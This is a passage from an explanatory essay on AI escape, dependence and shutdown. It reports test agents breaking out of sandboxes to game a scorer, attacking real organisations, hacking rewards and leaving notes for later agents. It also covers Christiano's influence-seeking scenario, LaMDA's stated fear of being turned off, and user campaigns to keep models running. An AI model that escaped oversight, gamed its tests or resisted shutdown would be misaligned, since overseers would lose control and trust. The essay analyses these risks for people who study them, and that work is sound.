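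Others put most of the blame on how people ran the tests. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these cases. Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment.

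Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to lumping the cases together. OpenAI's agents found their own way out, Anthropic and Meta had accidental connections, and AISI allowed access on purpose. He said that in every case nobody was monitoring the tests properly. This seems the most useful diagnosis for an operator, since watching the agents could have caught all three kinds of failure early. But monitoring also depends on how people respond to warnings, and OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

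Most of the systems reached the internet because of bad configuration, but that doesn't explain everything they did there. Two of the Claude models continued despite signs that their targets were real, while the research model and Gemini stopped. Anthropic thinks its newer models may be improving in this respect but cautions that three isolated incidents can't establish a trend. Hobbhahn is more worried that similar behaviour has turned up at several companies, all of which have enormous financial incentives to prevent it. He takes this as a sign that the problem is hard to fix.

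Marketing is a poor explanation for the July case, though some commentators suspected it. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted the suggestion that developers had staged the incidents to show how powerful their tools were. OpenAI did invite some suspicion by stressing the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" in its announcement and encouraging security teams to apply for access. But Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and reported it to the police before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI later admitted to missed warnings and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. Marketing also doesn't explain why Google and OpenAI kept other incidents quiet.

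The public record may well be incomplete. Booth explains that new laws in California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face attack fell below that threshold.

### Escaping to get a better score

OpenAI's models seem to have acted only to get a better result on a test, unlike Vinge's imagined prisoner, who wanted to get out of the house. The company described them as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, and Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that the main model "wasn't malicious; it was just doing what it was optimized to do." Outside investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer, and that the agents only rarely seemed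 motivated to deceive people (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly looked for ways around their environment when the tools they were supposed to use didn't work, and sometimes received rewards for it. One agent that was meant to recreate a program instead gained access to the original, copied the answer and got credit for a successful attempt. Rewards like this teach a model to treat getting past barriers as part of the task.

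A system can therefore escape without wanting freedom. Internet access was an instrumental goal in July, useful for the score in the way that staying switched on is useful to Omohundro's chess robot. A system that leaves only to find test answers has no reason to stay out once it has them, but one with an open-ended task, such as making as much money as possible for a company, would always have a reason. Asking a model whether it wants to escape would be a poor safety check, because the model could honestly answer no and still leave when its task gave it a reason to.

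### What the cases show about a superintelligence

These systems were far from superintelligent, since they misjudged obvious evidence and left enough traces for people to reconstruct what they had done. But they still found weaknesses that the barriers' builders had missed. A superintelligence would presumably find more, so operators can't assume that ordinary sandboxes would hold one. None of these systems had to escape from a physically disconnected computer, and the argument that a superintelligence could do so still rests on what it might persuade people to do.

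The incidents also don't show an AI system running independently of its developer. An agent can act on distant computers while its weights stay in place, so its developer can still stop it by shutting down the model. Anthropic reported that no Claude model copied itself out in any of its three cases. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model and restricted researchers' access to it.

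To survive a shutdown, a system would have to get its weights onto other computers and keep them running there, which means paying for the machines or using them without the owners noticing. OpenAI's agents took some steps that would help with this, using one outside account to relay their activity and another to store data. Mythos 5, however, failed to get the money for a phone number, which costs much less than a data centre. It needed the number to open an email account, and after trying several ways to get the money, it gave up and found a free email provider that didn't require one.

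The agents' notes outlasted individual agents more easily than a copy of the model would have. At AISI, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. These later agents had never run before, so resetting them would have made no difference. To make them start afresh, the testers would have had to find and delete everything the earlier agent had left on the internet.

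## How economies and institutions come to depend on an AI system

People change how they work when an AI system is useful to them. These changes are harder to undo than an escape, after which a developer can try to find and delete what the agent left on the internet. The changes can lead people to keep a system running even if it never escapes confinement and its off switch works perfectly.

### How dependence builds up

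In the earlier example, an electricity company uses an AI system to balance its grid. At first, the system saves fuel, and the company's engineers still check its advice against their own calculations. If they found a fault in it, they could stop using it that afternoon and lose only the savings.

Other companies then have to use AI too, because they will lose customers if the first company can sell electricity 5% more cheaply. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to erode human oversight in the same way, because a firm whose staff check every decision will be slower than one that lets its AI system act alone.

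The old method then dies out, usually without anyone deciding to abolish it. The engineers who could balance the grid by hand retire, and the company has little reason to train successors. People may stop learning or teaching a skill even before an AI can replace them, because they expect that it will. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". The resulting shortage of skilled people becomes another reason to adopt the AI.

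Meanwhile, other people come to rely on the system. It reacts faster than human controllers could, so the company connects more wind farms than they could have managed. Factory managers schedule work for the hours when the system predicts electricity will be cheap, perhaps without knowing that the predictions come from an AI system. By now, rehiring the retired engineers wouldn't be enough, because the grid has changed too much since they ran it.

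The company could have avoided this by keeping a second control room and staff who practised running the grid without AI. But it would have had to pay for both every year while its competitors didn't, and they would have seemed wasteful until the company needed them.

### How sure people must be before they switch a system off

A simple rule is to shut a system down when the probability of serious harm (p), multiplied by the size of that harm (H), exceeds the cost of the shutdown (C). The operators should therefore act when p is greater than C ÷ H. The table applies this rule to the electricity company, with H set at 1,000 in made-up units.

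| What a shutdown would mean | Cost | Suspicion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the fuel savings, while engineers do the work by hand | 10 | 1% |
| Months of poor service while the company retrains staff | 100 | 10% |
| Long blackouts, because the grid can't run without the system | 300 | 30% |
| Losses as great as the harm itself | 1,000 | 100% |

Operators could easily reach a 1% suspicion, perhaps after one strange test result. Few would ever be 30% sure that a system which had worked well for years was about to cause a disaster. The last row is close to Kaczynski's scenario of complete dependence.

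The more an economy depends on an AI system, the less the system has to manipulate its operators to avoid a shutdown. Suppose the operators will shut it down if the harm they expect from leaving it on exceeds the harm from shutting it down. Serious harm from the system would amount to 1,000 units, and the evidence, honestly presented, would make them 20% sure of it. If a shutdown would do 10 units of harm, a system trying to stay on has to bring their suspicion down to 1%, which would take remarkable persuasion. If a shutdown would do 100 units, it only has to bring their suspicion down to 10%, and a plausible explanation of one bad result might be enough. At 300 units, the operators would leave it on even if they were 20% sure, so it doesn't need to persuade them of anything.

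The rule assumes that the shutdown would work. If it has only a 50% chance of preventing the harm, perhaps because other copies are running elsewhere, the suspicion needed at a cost of 300 doubles from 30% to 60%. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. Waiting is often sensible, but if dependence doubles the cost every year, a shutdown that costs 10 today will cost 320 in five years. The operators would then need a 32% suspicion to justify a shutdown, compared with 1% now.

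Another assumption is that whoever makes the decision counts everybody's losses. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the research institute RAND, who says the "incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even in a simple case where building one is trivial, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. If a company expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, it would count the harm as 100 instead of 1,000. It would then accept a shutdown cost of 10 only if its suspicion reached 10%, and it would refuse a cost of 300 even if it were certain of the harm.

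The person who orders the shutdown has another reason to hesitate, because people would see the blackout it caused but not the disaster it prevented. Hall points out that people might also have to decide before they had all the information.

### Dependence that a system cultivates

The electricity company could become dependent on a system even if it was not trying to stay on. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a world where this happens widely, and then considers what would follow if some of the systems were also seeking influence. He begins with the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to win someone's vote than to help them work out how to vote.

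As people hand over more decisions to AI, institutions get better at hitting measurable targets without necessarily getting better at what the targets were for. People can fix this for a while by choosing better measures, but eventually that also becomes too complicated for them. Christiano doubts that there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time. A country that slowed this handover would fall behind economically and militarily.

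The second half of the essay adds the risk of systems that seek influence for their own ends. Developers train many candidate systems and keep those that perform well. An influence-seeking system would also perform well, because good work would earn it more responsibility. Early on, it would make itself useful and look harmless. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, it would gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from continuing to behave. Christiano thought the collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He found it hard to see how people could withstand it without a deliberate effort to reduce their dependence on machines, which might be very expensive.

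Dependence that grows by itself and dependence that an AI system cultivates look the same from outside for a long time, because in both cases people see a helpful system. One warning sign would be a choice that makes the system harder to replace without improving its service, such as advising an electricity company to close its spare control room. Even that would be weak evidence, since the advice does save money, and software companies have long made it hard for customers to leave. The difference matters more for prevention, because a rule requiring a spare control room would limit dependence that grows by itself, but a system cultivating dependence would have a reason to get around the rule.

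One reviewer of Christiano's essay agreed with earlier commenters that it gives few concrete details, but still found it more convincing than most descriptions of the future. Christiano didn't claim to know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He also saw a reason for hope, because training changes systems gradually and they might learn to do what people want before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

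The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection, arguing that people already hire agents who know more than they do, such as lawyers, and that research on these relationships gives little reason to expect clients' losses to keep growing as the agents get cleverer. His argument is less reassuring if similar AI systems have replaced the other lawyers and also do much of the court's work, because clients would then find it harder to switch lawyers or take a dishonest one to court.

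### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence could be disastrous even if no AI system sought power. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. A state that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. That reason would be much weaker if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits.

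A similar change could happen in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. Wages pay for much of that spending, so people who lost their jobs to AI would also lose influence as customers. They might live comfortably on income from shares or the state while having less and less say over what the economy produced. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

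People might use politics to protect themselves, but businesses that profited from replacing workers could spend some of that money on influencing politicians and public opinion. No single shutdown would stop this process, and *Gradual Disempowerment* says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes a process with many participants and no single defining event, and concludes that managing it would largely mean controlling how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met.

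*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios in which people gradually lose power assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But people who are losing power may interrupt that progress, since they can vote and protest long before they become powerless. Whether they would act in time depends on how visible the loss is, and Kulveit and colleagues expect economic growth to hide it.

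Another reply is that AI systems that faithfully served their users could warn them about the danger and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning individual systems is not enough. A manager whose AI correctly warns that replacing staff will harm society may still replace them, because a competitor is about to do the same. This suggests that good advice alone wouldn't solve the problem, but AI might still help people negotiate agreements that also bind the competitor. People who own no AI would have little bargaining power in such negotiations.

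### Whether people lose the skills that AI takes over

Some of the most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

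The study was not a randomized trial, so the doctors may have seen different patients in the second period. The drop could also reflect the season or a trend that had already begun.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) at least 5 mm across.

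| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI, but neither group differed significantly between the first and last periods. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a true fall to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. Training with AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies.

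So it is unclear whether using AI for some months erodes this skill. These doctors also kept practising, because they still had to move the camera and study the screen themselves. Engineers whose grid runs automatically get no such practice, and their successors might never learn the job. A hospital that lost its colonoscopy software might miss some growths, but it could still perform the procedure.

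### Outages, code and investment

Large computer failures give a rough idea of what suddenly shutting down a widely used AI system would do. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, stranding passengers most of whom had probably never heard of CrowdStrike. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and games for much of a day.

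AI caused neither of these failures. When ChatGPT stopped working for much of 10 June 2025, users complained, but airlines kept flying. Most people were using it to help with work they could still do without it. The same outage would do more damage to a company that had given whole jobs to AI agents.

The companies that build AI may be among the most dependent on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of the code for most of the company's teams, and leading laboratories increasingly use their models for research too. Without Claude, Anthropic's engineers could still write code themselves, though more slowly, so the company would lose less than 90% of its output. But a laboratory that suspected its newest model of misbehaving might need AI to search hundreds of thousands of test records for evidence. If its staff could no longer do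 this themselves, they would have to trust a model much like the one they suspected.

Investment in AI makes even people who never use it economically dependent on it. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that spending on computing equipment and software provided 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of the economy. Furman cautioned that other industries would probably have grown more without the AI boom. Still, companies are spending even more in 2026, and a government that ordered a general halt to AI would risk a recession. That risk deters a general halt far more than it deters the removal of one system.

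### How long it took the Pentagon to replace Claude

Anthropic won a $200 million US defence contract in July 2025, and according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026), its Claude models quickly became part of the military's daily work. The company then refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026). PBS explained that the technology was already embedded in military platforms.

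Some users moved quickly to drop Claude. FedScoop listed fairly ordinary civilian uses, such as writing analytical reports at the Commerce Department. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in early March that the Treasury and other agencies had begun removing Claude. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* described ten start-ups, all backed by the same investment firm, that had stopped using it for defence work within about a week.

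The military took longer to stop using Claude, and reportedly used it in the Iran war days after the order (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that installing a different model takes minutes, but technicians had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews, which takes much longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Kahn also worried that staff who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes would miss the different mistakes of a new model.

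Many users didn't want to switch from Claude. StratNews Global's *'Anthropic's Claude Model The Best,' Pentagon Staffers Reluctant To Give It Up* reported that staff and contractors considered it better than the alternatives. Some of the users in Capacity's report expected replacing it to take 18 months. In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

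The move went faster than those users had feared. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports Michael's claim that troops liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the move favourably. But even if the rest took several more months, the whole move would take much less than 18 months.

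A judge blocked the government's wider campaign against Anthropic in August, but the ruling left the military free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Seven months is a useful estimate of about how long it takes to replace a chatbot-like system when good alternatives exist. Claude summarized information on top of existing software and couldn't control weapons, so a system that ran operations by itself would probably take longer to remove. Seven months would also be far too slow in an emergency. If Claude had been dangerous, the Pentagon would have had to either do without it immediately or keep using a dangerous system during a war.

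The longer a system takes to replace, the more harm a shutdown does. Suppose being without the system does 10 units of harm a month, and the feared harm from leaving it running is 1,000 units. If replacement takes one month, a 1% suspected chance of the feared harm is enough to justify a shutdown. The chance must be 7% if replacement takes seven months, and 18% if it takes 18 months.

The Pentagon replaced one company's models with those of others, so its overall dependence on AI did not fall. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

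### Why removing one system may stay cheap, and when it would not

An economy can depend on AI without depending on any particular AI system. A city that can't do without electricity can still close one power station if the others can supply enough. Michael drew this lesson from the dispute and told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. It now wanted several, he said, because the leading company could change from month to month. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that by April, generals were calling small AI companies they had previously ignored.

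AI companies release new models every few months, so users get regular practice at switching. This is an advantage over older technology such as a bank's core software, which may stay in use for thirty years. But a customer who switches to the same company's next model still depends on that company. If developers use one model to help train the next, a hidden fault might also pass from the old one to the new.

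An AI system is easy to remove only while a good substitute exists. The Pentagon had several substitutes because the leading companies' models were close in ability. A superintelligence might have none, and people who switched it off would lose whatever only it could do.

Switching to another AI model also helps only if that model doesn't share the same fault. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real organizations during tests. If something in the companies' shared training methods had caused this, a customer worried about one model would have had little reason to trust the others. Removing all of them at once would cause the full disruption of doing without AI.

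Rivals also need enough spare computers to take over the work. Suppose that one company's system handles 40% of a country's AI work, and the other companies handle 60% and could each take on a tenth more. If the first system were shut down, the others could take over only 6 of its 40 percentage points, so most of its customers would have no service, however good the rival models were. Spare computers cost money, as the electricity company's second control room would, and competition gives companies the same reason to economise on them.

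The remaining danger is a system that learns on the job. A model that starts each task afresh is easy to replace, but one that has worked in a hospital for ten years may have learned thousands of things about the hospital's patients and equipment that nobody has written down. A more capable model could take its place within minutes but would lack that knowledge. Resetting the model would destroy the same knowledge, so the hospital might resist even this milder alternative to a shutdown.

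## How attachment and moral claims make people defend an AI system

The hospital would keep its old system because replacing it would make the service worse. People may also defend an AI system because they are fond of it, or because they believe that switching it off would wrong it. A good substitute doesn't remove these reasons. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may not want a cleverer one in its place. Under the shutdown rule described earlier, grief and guilt count against a shutdown even when the economic cost is close to zero.

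### Daily companionship

People become attached to machines easily. Ynetnews' *Users mourn as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* describes ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychologist and convinced users that it understood them. ELIZA did little more than turn people's statements into questions. Today's chatbots can hold a real conversation at any hour, and people talk to them for months, far longer than the conversations in the persuasion experiments lasted.

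In 2025, the nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. Strong attachment seems much rarer. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people, enough for a sizeable protest movement.

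Researchers at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were, on average, lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the time spent, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have used ChatGPT more.

Some companion apps also discourage people from leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes that users sent to popular apps and found that more than a third of the apps' replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, to prolong the conversation.

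Users can be very distressed when a company changes or closes a companion app. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes research on Replika, which removed erotic role-play in 2023. Users experienced the change as the death of their companion. After another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others grieved for it as they would for a person.

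### Believing that a system has feelings

In 2021, Google engineer Blake Lemoine began testing whether the company's unreleased chatbot, LaMDA, would produce hateful language. When he asked about its fears, LaMDA replied that it had "a very deep fear of being turned off", which would be "exactly like death for me". Lemoine told his managers that the system was sentient, meaning it could feel. They disagreed, so he invited a lawyer to represent it and spoke to congressional staff about what he considered Google's unethical conduct. Google put him on leave in June 2022 and fired him in July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded".

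The conversations were poor evidence that LaMDA had feelings. Lemoine had told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and then asked whether this was true. LaMDA agreed. When a *Washington Post* reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said the reporter had never treated it like a person, so it had given the answer it thought she wanted. But that would also explain why LaMDA agreed with him.

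Lemoine acted almost alone, but many people take seriously the possibility that AI systems are conscious. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, 67% of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have at least some conscious experience. People who used it more were more likely to think so. Fewer people agreed with a stronger claim in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a think tank. One in five Americans said that some AI system was already sentient, though 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

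Experts do not dismiss the idea either. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that such systems would exist by 2024 and a 25% chance by 2034, while the median member of the public gave 5% and 30%. All these surveys predate the current models, which are much better at talking about themselves.

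### How users brought back GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users liked its warmth. It could also be too agreeable, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it flatter people excessively.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands of people posted protests within hours, and one student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The next day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. They had access again on 9 August, according to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*. Altman called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for work, in a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Willison records a further promise of "plenty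 of notice" before any later retirement.

Lai studied 1,482 posts from 381 accounts in the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of these, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping the model or opposing changes to it. A post could count toward two reasons.

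| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The way it talked and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider ethical or social concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history of working together | 11% |

The table covers only people who cared enough to post, about ten times each on average, and most of GPT-4o's users never did. Still, it shows why offering a more capable model didn't satisfy the campaigners. Only about 2% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about finding an alternative.

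OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models let people select a friendlier tone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. Campaigners replied that the figure was misleading because ChatGPT switched people to newer models automatically and free users couldn't select GPT-4o.

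Wu found that posting peaked around this second removal, at a higher level than in August. OpenAI still went ahead on 13 February. About thirty people later held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters, bringing hundreds of paper cranes. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 counted 23,930 signatures on the main petition in October in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). It also reported that OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's later demands.

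The February protest was louder than the August one, but it failed. By then, far fewer people were using the model, and OpenAI had given notice and spent months improving its replacements. A company can evidently withdraw a well-loved product if it has time to prepare. But the August protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months, which would be a long delay if the model were dangerous.

OpenAI had not said that GPT-4o was dangerous, and restored it to please customers, so the case doesn't show that the company was unable to refuse. In an emergency, it would have had a stronger reason to refuse, but it would also have had to convince people who trusted the model more than they trusted the company. The campaign continued even though families had been suing OpenAI since August 2025 over harm they blamed on GPT-4o, and an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" had called it "an insufficiently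 aligned model" in November.

GPT-4o's users organised the protest themselves, starting the hashtag, writing the petitions and holding the vigil. The model had only talked to them in a way they liked, which its training had rewarded. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its removal. A system that aimed to keep running could deliberately encourage this attachment in millions of private conversations. Its users might do more than protest, since some GPT-4o users tried to build their own versions through the access OpenAI still sold to software developers.

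Complaints like these are now routine when a company retires a model. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users called the news "painful" (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

### The dispute over rights and the off switch

Customers who campaign to keep a product rely on the company's interest in pleasing them. If an AI system had legal rights, a court could stop the company from switching it off even if every customer agreed to the shutdown. In 2025, the Texas businessman Michael Samadi helped found the United Foundation of AI Rights, a small group that campaigns against deleting AI systems. Idaho and Utah had already passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood, in 2022 and 2024 respectively.

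The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told *The Guardian* in December 2025 that granting AI systems rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". Bengio said that models already showed signs of self-preservation in experiments, and thought people would want rights for them because they seem conscious, whatever is happening inside them.

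Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, is more worried about what developers teach their systems. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he argues that AI systems have no feelings and that controlling a system that believes it may be conscious and that it has rights "may well be impossible". He criticizes Anthropic for training Claude on a document in which the company says it is unsure whether Claude is a *moral patient*, a being whose interests count morally. In an earlier essay quoted by Willison (2025), he urged developers to build AI that doesn't claim to suffer or to want a life of its own.

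The opposing argument is that people could be harming a great many minds without knowing it, because there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine. Prospect's *Why the precautionary principle may require us to give rights to AI* (2022) suggests erring on the side of protection until someone can settle the question. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had noted in their paper on oracles that controlling such a system could raise moral problems if it had interests of its own. For example, resetting an oracle after every answer could be wrong if each reset ended something that could be wronged.

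Suleyman accepts some of this moral reasoning. Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* that Suleyman would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious. He also wants developers to stop training a system if it shows signs of being able to feel or suffer, according to *זה יהיה חסר אחריות* (2026) on the Israeli news site ynet. This is in tension with his advice on design. A system trained never to claim feelings would deny having them whether it had any or not, so its denials would be worthless as evidence. Claims of feeling from a system trained to consider that it might be conscious are hardly better, as Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA suggest. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from studying how the system works inside.

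Bengio's warning applies most directly to a right to keep running, which an AI system's rights need not include. Many countries' laws protect dogs from cruelty but allow a vet to put down a dangerous one. Companies can own property and sign contracts, but a court can still dissolve them. An AI system could have some protection from mistreatment while its operators kept the power to stop it. The remaining worry is political, since people who had come to see a system as a person might not accept that limit for long.

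Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, objected to Bengio's view on different grounds, arguing that people could not live safely with digital minds if they relied on control and coercion. That may be good advice for a cooperative system, but it gives little help to an operator who suspects that a system is only pretending to cooperate.

### Stopping a system without deleting it

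Much of this conflict comes from treating a shutdown as a death. An operator who stops every copy of a system but keeps its weights can start it again later. If the system turns out not to be dangerous, or if people come to believe that it has interests that matter, restarting it can undo most of the harm from the shutdown. The harm from leaving a dangerous system running may be irreversible. This is a strong reason to shut down a system suspected of being dangerous before debating its moral status.

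Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it has used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing the weights is cheap, since a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running old models for the public costs far more, which Anthropic gives as its reason for retiring them.

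Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company also gave the model a newsletter because it had expressed interest in sharing its thoughts. Anthropic calls these steps experimental and is unsure whether its models have any moral status.

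One of Anthropic's reasons is safety. After results like those of the blackmail experiment, it hopes that a gentler retirement will give models less cause to resist. This might help with a model that has picked up a fear of deletion from human writing. It does less to address the instrumental argument, because a system in storage can't finish its task. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested restarting old models from time to time, but that would remove a system's reason to resist only if it could finish its work in those periods.

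Keeping the weights wouldn't fully satisfy attached users either, because they want to talk to the model, but it might reduce the pressure. GPT-4o's supporters first demanded the model back, and by July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group was asking OpenAI to at least promise not to delete it.

The coalition's main demand, however, was for OpenAI to publish the weights so that anyone could run the model. This may pose little danger with GPT-4o, which many newer models have overtaken, but it would make a superintelligence practically impossible to shut down, because its operator could never find and stop every copy. Even stored weights need guarding, because a sympathetic employee could leak them or restart the system without permission.

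## Why switching off or resetting a system may fail

Operators who decide to shut a system down must still be able to do it. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that people "always have something to stop them". That is true of a system that runs only on machines its operator controls, but much less certain once the system is running on other people's machines. A reset also has limits, even when the operator controls every machine.

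### When the operator controls the machines

A model is a very long calculation, so it stops when its computers lose power, however clever it is. The operator doesn't need the system's cooperation to turn off the power, end the program while leaving the computers on, or disconnect the network, which leaves the system running but unable to reach anyone outside the building.

Anthropic withdrew two leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all its customers at once in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic could presumably still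 run the models itself during the suspension, so this was not a full shutdown. The measure was also blunt, since it cut off Americans, whom the rule didn't cover.

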